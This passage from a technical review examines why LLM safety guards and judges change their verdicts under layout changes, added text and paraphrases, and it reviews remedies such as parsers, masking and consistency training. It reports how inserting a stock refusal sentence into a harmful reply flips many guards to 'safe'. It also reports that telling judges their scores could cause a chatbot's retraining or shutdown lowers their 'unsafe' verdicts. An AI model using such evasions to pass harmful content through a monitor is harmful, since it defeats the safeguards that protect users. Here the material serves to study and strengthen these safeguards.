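Small amounts of irrelevant text seem to matter much less. When Alloula and colleagues shuffled their explanations so that each prompt came with one meant for another prompt, the judges' F1 scores hardly changed. The judges included Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and NVIDIA's Nemotron guard. Some verdicts still flipped, and Nemotron's flipped most often, whether the explanations were relevant or not.

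### Text added to the judge's instructions

Two studies left the judged material unchanged and added text to the instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) added irrelevant details, such as version numbers and review notes, to the end of the safety policy. This flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from "safe" to "unsafe", the opposite of the Wikipedia passages' effect. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate, but it also changed 6.8% of its verdicts when given identical input again, so the added details probably account for only about 4 percentage points of its 10.5%.

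In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told three general-purpose judges that their scores would have consequences for the chatbot, such as retraining or shutdown. The share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3% on borderline replies, came from a judge that sampled its answers at random. The paper doesn't report how often that judge would have changed its verdicts anyway, so the true effect could be smaller.

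### Different weak spots

Enough of these studies tested Llama Guard 4 to allow a rough comparison of effect sizes. Tone-only additions flipped 1.7% of its correct verdicts on average, and the educational context flipped 12.3%. Adding five retrieved passages changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful questions, and about nine in ten of those changes were new errors, so roughly a fifth of all the harmful questions went from caught to missed. The studies used different test items, but the effects differ enough in size that their order is probably right.

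Llama Guard 4 did much better when it judged replies. Of the three Llama Guards, it changed its verdicts most often as an input guard and least often as an output guard. In contrast, gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable of the five input guards but the least stable output guard, with a flip rate of 15%.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, built from gpt-oss-20b, resisted all nine additions in *Style Over Substance*. Its extra safety training may have helped, but She and colleagues didn't test it with retrieved passages, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-20b.

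## Proposed explanations and the evidence for each

Most experiments so far have measured how often verdicts change without establishing the cause. Six causes are plausible, and several could affect the same guard at once. The best direct evidence is for shortcuts that guards learn from their training data, but researchers have demonstrated these with refusal sentences, not with bullets, numbers or code.

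### Mismatch with the training format

A guard learns to distinguish safe from unsafe content by training on labelled examples. If all the examples share one layout, they don't show how the guard should treat other layouts. If this explanation is right, guards should make more errors on layouts that look less like their training data, and guards trained on the same layout should make errors on the same unfamiliar ones.

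TS-Guard was trained on JSON and performed poorly on shell commands, which fits the first prediction. StepGuard was also trained on JSON but its performance stayed stable, which goes against the second prediction, so training format can't be the whole cause.

In *ToolRosetta*, TS-Guard reads the step as running text, while StepGuard gets a record of the tool's name and arguments that a parser has already extracted. The record could hide some layout changes from StepGuard, but it still contains the shell command as an argument. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron also get such a record, and shell commands still made them raise many more false alarms, so a parsed record isn't enough to make a guard stable.

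The prose results also fit this explanation poorly. A shell action keeps the "Action" line and the JSON wrapper that TS-Guard saw in training, while an English sentence has neither. Yet prose flipped TS-Guard's verdicts only 2.2 percentage points more often than the placebo did, compared with 15.6 points for shell commands. TS-Guard's underlying language model may have been trained on far more English than shell code before guard training, which could account for the difference. But if the relevant training data includes everything the model was ever trained on, the explanation no longer predicts much.

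Training on the test format doesn't guarantee good results. In Kim's experiments, the versions of Qwen3Guard trained on numbered lists still missed two thirds of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 did badly with every template, and Kim suggests that its "internal representations may not generalize well to compressed formats". This is a conjecture, because Kim recorded only verdicts and didn't examine the representations. The same guard also did well with all three templates on the smaller test set.

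### Shortcuts from the training labels

A shortcut is a surface feature that a classifier uses because it was correlated with one label in the training data. If safety classifiers rely on shortcuts, adding such a feature without changing the rest of the text should shift their verdicts towards that label. Adding unrelated text of similar length should have less effect.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with refusals. They first counted labels in two datasets that developers use to train guards. WildGuardMix has 21,286 replies to harmful prompts, of which 10,651 are refusals, all labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.58%) are labeled "harmful". The imbalance probably arises because chatbots with safety training supply most of the safe replies in such datasets, usually by refusing, and chatbots without it supply the harmful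 ones.

A guard trained on this data could score well by treating any refusal as a sign of safety. That fails when a reply contains a refusal and then gives the harmful material anyway. Feng and colleagues added one of three stock refusal sentences to harmful replies, leaving the original text intact, and calculated:

flip rate = harmful replies that at least one sentence flips to "unharmful" / all harmful replies

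As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contain no refusal, including a fact about geography. The table shows the results for sentences placed at the start of 282 harmful replies from WildGuardMix's test set.

| Guard | Training data | Flipped by a refusal | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
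| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's flip rate understates the effect because the denominator includes replies that the guard missed even without the added refusal. It caught only 67% of the unaltered replies, so a refusal sentence could undo more than half of its detections. For the larger versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, refusals flipped the verdict on only about 2 percentage points more replies than the controls did, or six replies. Flip rates were sometimes much higher when the refusal was placed elsewhere in the reply, reaching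 59% for WildGuard on a second test set, but the controls were tested only at the start.

The ranking fits the shortcut explanation. WildGuard has the most imbalanced training data and the highest flip rate, while the two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it rarely flip. Aegis2 includes 5,200 synthetic safe replies, many of which offer other help or explain the danger instead of just refusing.

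However, these guards also differ in their base models, sizes and training methods. Feng and colleagues don't report how many harmful refusals Aegis2 contains, so it is unclear whether the association is weaker there. They also didn't run the decisive experiment, which would be to train one guard twice, once on the original data and once with harmful refusals added.

The guards seem to respond to the idea of refusing, not to single words. A fragment of a refusal flipped 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and the complete sentence flipped 21.4%, while the part of the sentence that doesn't refuse flipped none. Some guards also label refusals separately from harm. When a refusal sentence changed Qwen3Guard 8B's verdict to harmless, the refusal label changed only 19% of the time, so mistaking the reply for a refusal can't be the only cause.

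### Switching off parts of the guard

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard that carry the shortcut. They considered two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and neurons in the MLP layers process each position separately. The guard's weights stayed frozen, and training adjusted only a set of on/off gates, M, with one gate per component:

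L = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_sparse

The first term is small when the components that M leaves on reproduce the guard's proper verdicts. The second is small when the components that M switches off, used on their own, reproduce the flipped verdicts. The third keeps the number of switched-off components small. For most guards, the training set had 300 cases in which a refusal had flipped a correct verdict, plus 150 ordinary replies to protect normal behaviour. After training, Feng and colleagues permanently switched off the components that M had selected, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total.

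Across the seven treated guards, the average flip rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. WildGuard's fell from 37.7% to 2.9%. The gates were trained only on refusals at the start of replies, but flips caused by refusals elsewhere in the reply also became rarer, as did flips on a dataset not used in training. The guards could still recognise real refusals, with F1 scores changing by at most 2.1 points. So the shortcut seems to depend partly on components that the guards don't need.

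Some of the improvement may come from guards flagging more replies as harmful overall. Average recall on unaltered replies rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed about the same, which means more false alarms. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the published scores imply that the false-positive rate rose from about 6% to 12%. A guard that is more inclined to answer "harmful" is harder to flip to "safe" with any sentence. This can't explain much of WildGuard's improvement, because its false-positive rate rose only from about 2% to 3%. Retesting the control sentences after the treatment, or switching off the same number of components at random, would have helped show how much of the improvement came from this.

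The shortcut also involves more than one kind of component. Switching off only attention heads left WildGuard's flip rate at 16.0%. Switching off only neurons brought the flip rate to zero, but the guard's recall fell to 30%.

Bullets, numbers or code could become shortcuts in the same way. If most numbered lists in a training set were instructions for something dangerous, a guard might learn to treat numbered lists as a sign of danger. But no one appears to have published a count of how often each layout is labeled safe or unsafe in a guard's training data. In the tool-call results, four guards raised more false alarms on shell commands, which is at least compatible with their having learned to associate such commands with danger. StepGuard's training on matched safe and unsafe actions should weaken such associations.

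### Patterns that probes learn

Other evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations instead of its text output. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets. They detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two unfamiliar collections.

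One possible reason is that the probes relied on grammatical form. Most harmful prompts in their training data were questions and most harmless ones were commands, but most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts were commands. A much simpler program that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar datasets, so high accuracy there doesn't require understanding harm.

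Wang and colleagues tested the role of form more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making a weapon might become a question about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the original phrasing, and for the models and datasets in this second test, the probes correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. (One caption describes the first result as high accuracy, but the numbers and the paraphrasing test make sense only if it means false alarms.)

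This is good evidence that phrasing alone can trigger a false alarm, but weaker evidence about layout, because the paraphrases changed wording and sentence structure together.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found features closer to layout, such as email formatting and patterns typical of code. The study combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets in the main comparison contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of these datasets also revealed the label.

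Fomin compared two ways of testing a probe. Ordinary cross-validation tests it on new prompts from datasets used in training, while leave-one-dataset-out testing uses a dataset excluded from training. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUC was 0.996 with the first method and 0.912 with the second. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

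To find features that depended on particular datasets, Fomin broke the activations into more interpretable features with a sparse autoencoder, and then measured how much each feature's weight in the classifier survived the removal of a dataset:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

A value near 1 means that feature j stays useful whichever dataset is missing, while a value near zero or below means that its usefulness depends on a particular dataset. With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama (28%) counted as shortcuts. This share depends heavily on the cut-off, rising from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

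Removing all 14 features changed AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on new datasets, and suggests that other features compensate when these are removed. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points, with effects on individual datasets ranging from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Signs of a prompt's source and signs of its harmfulness seem to overlap, so removing one also removes part of the other.

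The experiment shows that the gap doesn't depend on those 14 features, but if other features took over, some of them could be shortcuts too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) goes further than the experiment supports when it says the earlier work found that dataset shortcuts "do not causally account for the gap".

David and Fomin's experiment suggests that adding an instruction to the prompt also affects how well probes generalise. After the user's message, they added a short instruction to classify the input, and they read the probe at the end of that instruction. On unfamiliar datasets, this raised AUC by 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma when the classes were "malicious" and "benign". With the meaningless classes "A" and "B", the gains were 3.6 and 2.7 points. An unrelated fact about the ocean made no difference for Llama but added 1.3 points for Gemma. So the form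 of the instruction accounted for most of the improvement, and a probe can generalise better without anyone removing a shortcut from its training data.

Fomin's findings are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues, because a guard can react strongly to one inserted sentence even if its poor results on a new dataset have many other causes.

### Information lost in conversion

Some changes in a guard's verdict are justified because the conversion removed relevant information. The condensed templates delete the chatbot's replies and, in the two list forms, the speaker labels. If this were the main cause, verdicts would differ mainly between full dialogues and condensed versions. Bulleted and numbered lists would get nearly the same verdicts, since they contain the same words. Restoring the missing parts should restore the original verdicts.

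Llama Guard 3's results fit this explanation, because it did much worse on condensed conversations and equally badly with bullets and numbers. Qwen3Guard's results don't fit at all, because its recall rose sharply with bullets and fell with numbers. Both results are confounded, since condensing also changed the training and the messages that each guard classified.

In a cleaner test, removing the agent's stated reason from tool calls often changed more verdicts than writing the calls as code did. Missing information therefore matters, but it can't explain the false alarms on Python calls, which kept every argument. Shell commands lose the arguments' types. That seems unlikely to make a guard block a hotel booking, but no one has tested shell commands with the types added back.

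### Tokenisation

Before a language model receives text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. Small changes to the text can change where the tokeniser cuts. For example, the same word may become different tokens after a space and after a quotation mark. The same words can therefore reach the model as different numbers in a list, a JSON record and a line of Python.

Arbitrary changes in where the tokeniser splits text do not seem to explain the flips on their own. If they did, trivial edits should also cause many flips, and there would be no obvious reason for most flips to go in one direction. In *ToolRosetta*, a trailing space flipped 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts on AgentDojo, while shell commands flipped 19.4%. Of the 208 verdicts on safe actions that changed with shell commands, 196 went from allowed to blocked.

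But the placebo gives only a rough limit. It adds one space at the end, while a shell rewrite changes the tokens around every argument, and those effects could add up. For the four guards that receive a parsed record, the parser may have dropped the space before it reached the guard. Their low placebo rates, all below 1% on AgentDojo, are therefore weak evidence about tokenisation.

*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that, on other tasks, changing only the separator between the worked examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. But the separator also marks where one example ends and the next begins, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of tokenisation either. A cleaner experiment would give a guard the same text tokenised in two different ways.

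### Unstable fine-tuning on little data

Training a separate guard for each format on little data can make differences between random seeds look like an effect of format. If this explanation is right, guards trained on the same format with different seeds should also differ widely, and testing a single trained guard on every format should show no difference of this kind.

Kim's Nemotron runs with bullets are the clearest example, but Qwen3Guard's gap between bullets and numbers is too large for seeds alone to explain.

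Instability can't cause TS-Guard's gap between JSON and shell commands, because the weights were the same for both. It could still help explain why TS-Guard is sensitive to format and StepGuard isn't. *ToolRosetta* tested one released version of each, and a second training run on the same data might have produced a more stable TS-Guard or a less stable StepGuard. Its results therefore can't show whether the difference between the guards comes from their training methods or from chance.

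### The general format sensitivity of language models

Most current guards are language models or grew out of one, and language models are sensitive to format on tasks that have nothing to do with safety. The standard early reference is *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), by Sclar and colleagues. They wrote a grammar that generates equivalent prompt formats. One format might label its fields "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars, and another might use different spacing, capitals or separators. Their measure is the spread between the best and worst format:

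spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The largest spread was 76 percentage points, which is not typical, and the models are now old. Testing more formats can also widen such a range but cannot narrow it.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews later work and concludes that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models. One of its examples is Llama 2 70B, whose best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, but that model is several generations old. He and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found some sensitivity in both, but less in GPT-4.

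Part of the effect can come from scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models on seven tasks, using five kinds of output instruction. Sensitivity to format differed sharply between models, and much of the difference in accuracy was associated with whether a program could parse the answer. A correct answer in the wrong form gets no credit. The same problem could affect any guard whose verdict a program has to extract from generated text, as in Kim's search for the word "unsafe", but not a guard that outputs only a score.

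No format seems to be best in general. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models the same invented facts as Markdown, plain text, prose and a table. Up to about 64,000 tokens, the models recalled nearly everything in every format. Near the limits of what the models could handle, recall varied with format, by as much as 48 points for one model at 128,000 tokens. Neither of the two format rankings Eliav had predicted held, and the best format for one model and length was the worst for another.

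Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, also found that format matters most when a task is hard for the model. A model rewrote a brief containing twelve facts, then rewrote the result five more times in the same format. The share of facts that survived differed between the best and worst of five formats by 2.3 percentage points with a strong model and by 20.5 points with a weak model of 1.5 billion parameters. The weak model still wrote valid JSON 99% of the time, so it had lost the facts themselves rather than broken the format. The two models also differed in family and numerical precision, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

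These findings suggest that strong guards should be less sensitive than weak ones, and that the worst format should vary from guard to guard. Gemini and Claude were very stable on tool calls, and in Kim's experiments no template was best for every guard. In all three guard families where Feng and colleagues could compare sizes, smaller versions were generally easier to flip with a refusal than larger ones.

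But StepGuard has only 4 billion parameters and was among the most stable guards in *ToolRosetta*. On AgentDojo, shell commands caused more false alarms than Python for all four sensitive guards. General sensitivity to format doesn't predict that all four would shift in the same direction, while a learned association between shell commands and danger would. General sensitivity also makes format effects in guards unsurprising without explaining what produces them.

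### No known component for bullets, numbers or code

No known study has traced the different effects of bullets, numbering and code to a component inside a guard. The masking experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns refusals. Applying their method to a guard would require pairs of inputs that should receive the same verdict but receive different ones. The 196 safe actions that TS-Guard blocked only when they were written as shell commands would be a good first set to test.

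| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with training format | More errors on layouts unlike the training data | TS-Guard, trained on JSON, raised more false alarms on shell commands | StepGuard, also trained on JSON, stayed stable; prose affected TS-Guard less than shell |
| Shortcuts from training labels | A feature pulls verdicts towards the label it went with | Refusals flipped 37.7% of harmful replies for WildGuard, and 2.9% after masking | Untested for bullets, numbers and code; removing 14 shortcut features hardly changed probes' AUC |
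| Information lost in conversion | Big changes only where content is missing | Removing the agent's stated reason flipped many verdicts | Python calls kept every argument and still caused false alarms |
| Tokenisation | Trivial edits flip many verdicts, in no set direction | A trailing space flipped 3.4% of TS-Guard's verdicts | Shell commands flipped 19.4%, mostly towards blocking |
| Unstable fine-tuning | Large differences between seeds within one format | Nemotron's recall on bullets ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% | TS-Guard changed its verdicts with its weights fixed |
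| General format sensitivity | Weak models suffer more; the worst format varies | Gemini and Claude were stable; no template suited every guard | StepGuard is small but stable; four guards did worst with shell |

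## Remedies that have been tested

The parser in *ToolRosetta*, which restores the original JSON call, is the only remedy so far that completely removes a format effect, but it works only on simple strings of code. Researchers have also trained guards to give paraphrases the same label, and trained guards on several kinds of input. Both approaches improved the guards' scores, but neither study compared bulleted, numbered and code versions of the same content or reported false-positive rates.

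Two narrower remedies, using the content-only grading prompt and switching off the components that carry the refusal shortcut, reduced flips caused by added text. Nobody appears to have tried either on layout changes.

### Fixing the input format

The simplest precaution is to use the prompt format that the guard's developer documents. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) shows that this takes care. Llama Guard 3 comes with a chat template, but WildGuard doesn't, so a tester has to copy its format from the reference code. Both formats already include the special marker that opens the text, so if the tokeniser adds another, every later token moves by one position.

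A program can also misread a classifier's verdict. WildGuard writes "Harmful request:" before its verdict, so a program that scores the first generated token gets a nearly meaningless number. To catch such mistakes, the paper adds up the probabilities of the two verdict words at the position where the verdict should appear. If the sum isn't close to 1, the set-up is wrong.

These steps stop set-up errors from looking like format sensitivity, but they don't change the content's layout. Operators who also want to control layout have to convert the content into a standard form. *HazardAuditor* (2026), a guard for computer-use agents, converts the record of an agent's run into text and wraps it in a delimiter that marks it as untrusted.

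Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, describe stricter rules from the social media platform Xiaohongshu. Their classifier, a language model with 8 billion parameters, labels accounts as risky, borderline or harmless. A program writes out every account as the same sequence of sections, with one field per line in a fixed order. An invented account in this style might look like this:

```
[Profile]
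- Account age: 3 years
- City: Lisbon
[Recent posts]
- Title: Four days in Belém
- Body: The museums are close to the river.
[Abuse reports]
- None
```

Empty sections stay in place, so the model can tell an account with no abuse reports from one whose reports are missing from the input. The program includes only the ten most recent posts, which keeps the length fairly stable.

Wu and colleagues don't measure the effect of these rules. Their main result is that extra training on the platform's policies raised recall from 56.2% to 71.3% at a threshold where 95% of flags were correct, and both models in that comparison received the same layout.

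A fixed layout also left the classifier sensitive to the surrounding text. Cutting redundant wording from the policy, while keeping every rule, lowered recall from 71.3% to 66.9% at a fixed precision above 90%, but hardly changed it at 90%. Wu and colleagues warn that a few borderline accounts can shift recall at the stricter level, but a drop of 4.4 points is about 26 of the 596 risky accounts.

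This method suits data that an operator already holds in separate fields. A chat message or a pasted list has no such fields, so someone would first have to define them.

### Reversible conversions and rewrites

A conversion is reversible if a program can recover the original from the result, as with the Python and shell calls in *ToolRosetta*. Replacing a list's numerals with hyphens is reversible if the numerals only count the items from 1 upwards, but even then a sentence such as "skip step 3" becomes harder to follow. In the Xiaohongshu system, the fixed field order loses no information, but the ten-post limit excludes any further posts from the classifier's input.

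A language model's rewrite can't be reversed, and it may remove the words that made a text harmful. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss in another Xiaohongshu system. A model called NoteCap turns each post into five fields: the topic, the subtopic, the type of expression, a short statement of the main claim, and several suspicious passages copied word for word. An encoder turns these fields into a list of numbers, which the system uses to find the 16 most similar posts in a library of labelled cases. The system then sets the label by a vote among those that are similar enough.

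Lu and colleagues tested this rewriting by giving the same encoder the original text, a language model's summary or NoteCap's fields. They used 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts about conflict between men and women, and CoPro, a public set of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites of them. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published recall for safe items.

| Text given to the encoder | Posts: recall | Posts: false-positive rate | CoPro: recall | CoPro: false-positive rate |
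|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.6% | 31.2% | 65.8% | 33.1% |
| Summary | 72.5% | 25.5% | 72.6% | 26.7% |
| NoteCap's fields | 85.2% | 12.0% | 87.9% | 11.6% |

Recall rose and false positives fell, so the system got better at separating safe from unsafe content.

But the three versions contain different words, so comparing them isn't a test of layout. NoteCap also selects the passages that look risky, which is already part of the classifier's task, and it was trained to do so on 100,000 annotated posts. The gain over the summary could come from the copied passages, the division into fields or this training. *CaseLaw* has no test in which the same post is formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or code.

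Rewriting can also add noise. Lu and colleagues had three general-purpose models extract the fields five times from each of 5,000 posts. Depending on the model, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 12% to 23% of safe posts and 8% to 18% of unsafe ones, but they never changed with NoteCap. A different set of similar cases doesn't always produce a different verdict, and average recall varied little between runs. Still, an operator who adds a rewriting step should measure how much the whole system's output, including the rewriter's, varies when the same input is run repeatedly.

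### Measuring flips on paraphrases

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm trained guards to give a reply and its paraphrases the same score. They tested a small and a large version of Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The score in this study is the probability that a reply is safe, so a reply scoring below 0.5 counts as unsafe.

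Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about prejudice against minority groups. It then paraphrased its answers and judged whether each paraphrase had kept the original meaning.

Pinneri and Louizos checked that last step on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs the model accepted as equivalent, only 64% had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. Requiring the model to give a probability of at least 0.95 raised this to 83% but rejected 85% of the truly similar pairs. The filter probably did better on the paraphrases themselves, since most of those should have been genuine, while only a quarter of the rated pairs were truly similar.

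Some paraphrases still changed the meaning. One of the paper's examples rewrites "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which raised Llama Guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence allows authorised people in, so a guard could reasonably score it differently.

The flip rate here is the share of replies whose verdict changes under at least one paraphrase, so it is higher than the chance that a single paraphrase changes the verdict. If each of ten paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, about 40% of replies would count as flipped.

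The table shows flip rates before and after training, grouped by the score of the original reply.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe (0–0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25–0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% → 22.2% | 83.3% → 60.8% | 0.25% → 0.56% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% → 7.3% | 76.9% → 46.3% | 0.80% → 0.96% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60.0% → 0.0% | 23.6% → 15.8% | 0.06% → 0.00% |
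| Granite Guardian 2B | 35.7% → 9.0% | 48.6% → 36.2% | 0.77% → 0.44% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% → 5.3% | 50.0% → 42.5% | 0.58% → 0.28% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% → 3.0% | 51.4% → 16.2% | 0.49% → 0.50% |

Before training, paraphrasing rarely changed the guards' verdicts on replies scored as clearly safe but often changed them on replies scored as clearly unsafe. The unsafe groups may be very small. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the published flip rate for all replies scored below 0.5 is 59.09%, which matches 13 flips out of 22. If a guard passes nearly everything, some of the few replies it flags may score low because of unusual wording, and paraphrasing them would tend to change the verdict to safe.

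A separate set of refusals, written and checked by hand, gives clearer evidence of error. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average safety score of 0.98, but the same refusal must have scored below 0.04 after at least one prompt. That low score was a false alarm because a refusal is harmless, though the high average means such cases were rare.

### Training for consistent scores

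The training needs no human labels, because it takes its target from the guard's own scores on a set of paraphrases. Each score p becomes a log-odds value z:

z = log(p / (1 − p))

The program then uses the quartiles of these values to measure whether they have a long tail on one side:

skew = (Q3 + Q1 − 2 × Q2) / (Q3 − Q1)

If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th. Otherwise it is the 40th, slightly towards the unsafe side. Training then reduces the average distance between the scores and the target t:

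L = average of |p_i − t|

Suppose five paraphrases score 0.30, 0.32, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. The skew is about 0.77, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.32. Training then pulls the outlier at 0.90 down towards the main group. Using the mean would have set the target at 0.49, almost on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos also tried the mean and the median as targets. The mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but it pushed scores upwards so much that some guards no longer rated any reply as confidently unsafe. A guard that calls everything safe never flips, so a low flip rate is worth little without a measure of accuracy. The skew-based target did better in this respect. On BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels, accuracy rose for five of the six guards, by 1.6 percentage points on average across all six. (The paper's figure of about 2.5% is a relative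 increase.)

The skew-based method can't correct an error that a guard makes on most paraphrases. If the guard gives four harmful paraphrases a safety score of 0.9 and a fifth 0.2, the target will be near 0.9, and training will teach the guard to miss the fifth one too.

### How much did consistency improve?

The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction in flips. It comes from averaging the three score groups equally, however many replies each one contains. The groups also change when a guard becomes less confident, even if its verdicts stay the same. The paper's own experiment with temperature scaling shows how misleading this can be. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by a constant T:

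new score = 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T))

A score of 0.5 has z = 0, so the method leaves it unchanged. No other score crosses 0.5 either, so the method can't change any verdict. It still lowered ShieldGemma 9B's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, because it moved stable replies into that group.

Dividing the replies at 0.5 avoids this problem. For replies originally scored as unsafe, the average flip rate across the six guards then falls from 68% to 45%. For replies originally scored as safe, the average rises from 1.6% to 2.6%, and the rate increases for five of the six guards. Most replies in ordinary traffic are safe, so the total number of flips could stay the same or rise.

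False alarms may have increased as well. The paper gives no false-positive rates, but they can be estimated for Llama Guard 3 8B from its accuracy and F1 scores, assuming that F1 treats "safe" as the positive class, which ShieldGemma's scores make likely. After training, correctly flagged unsafe replies rose from 31.4% to 35.0% of all test items, while correctly passed safe replies fell from 41.1% to 39.6%, so the guard caught more harm partly by flagging more replies overall.

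Greater consistency also didn't make a weak guard accurate. ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate fell the most, by 81%, but the model still classified only 49% of the BeaverTails replies correctly.

Pinneri and Louizos then tested whether the training carried over to styles it hadn't included: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate language. The flip rate for confidently unsafe replies fell for all six guards, but for confidently safe replies it fell for three and rose for three. Among the safe replies, Granite Guardian 8B's rate rose from 18.9% to 26.9%, and Llama Guard 3 8B's from 6.5% to 10.0%. Pinneri and Louizos describe the gains as generalising, which is true for unsafe replies but only partly true overall.

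Bullets, numbering and code weren't among these styles. Changing the layout usually doesn't change the words, so consistency might be easier to learn than with pirate language, but the study can't show that. The training takes little compute, since it runs on one graphics card and adjusts only a small adapter, but it requires access to the guard's weights.

### Training on several kinds of input

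Pham and colleagues trained UniGuard on multiple versions of each safety case, which they call views. They chose 1,000 cases from four public datasets and took the user's prompt, and any chatbot reply, directly from the source. A language model then wrote the other views as conversations, records of single agents and records of several agents working together. This produced 8,482 examples, about 70% of them agent records.

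The generated views are new text rather than conversions of the original, because the model is instructed to "generate one new safety case" and not to copy the source. A prompt about a privacy leak might become an invented scenario in which an agent sends a customer's details to the wrong person. The views therefore differ in events and wording as well as layout, and one case can have both safe and unsafe views.

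UniGuard starts from the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, and adds a classifier that outputs a probability. Its training combines three losses:

L = L_classification + 0.3 × L_contrastive + L_calibration

The classification loss rewards the correct label for each view. The contrastive loss works on the guard's internal representation of the text. For a view i and a partner p from the same case with the same label, it is:

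−log( exp(s_ip / 0.07) / Σ_a exp(s_ia / 0.07) )

Here s is the similarity between two representations, and the sum covers the other views available for comparison in the same training batch. The loss falls when view i is closer to its partner than to views of other cases.

The calibration loss compares the guard's confidence on one view with the average probability it gives the correct label on the partner views. It penalises differences above 0.05, with twice the weight if the guard is too confident.

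Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks with kinds of input that weren't in its training data. ATBench has agent records in an unfamiliar log format. PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench supply a policy, and UniGuard has to detect whether the behaviour violates it. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
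| Original Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 | 23.6 |
| Classification loss only | 46.7 | 55.0 | 65.5 | 55.7 |
| Classification and contrastive losses | 66.0 | 66.8 | 74.8 | 69.2 |
| Full UniGuard | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 | 68.7 |

Ordinary classification training on the new examples produced about 32 points of the 45-point average gain, and the contrastive loss added 13 more. The calibration loss didn't raise F1, but it made the guard's confidence scores much more reliable on all three benchmarks.

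Replacing the contrastive loss with a penalty for different predictions on views of the same case lowered F1 scores by only 0.0 to 0.6 points. That penalty is similar to the training in *Guarding the Meaning*, so the exact form of the consistency loss may not matter much.

The training had little effect on the original tasks. Across eight tests on ordinary prompts and replies, F1 fell by an average of 0.35 points. Agent records were the most useful views. Leaving out the single-agent records lowered scores by about 4 points on both ATBench and PolicyGuardBench, while leaving out prompts, replies or conversations lowered them by less than half a point on any benchmark.

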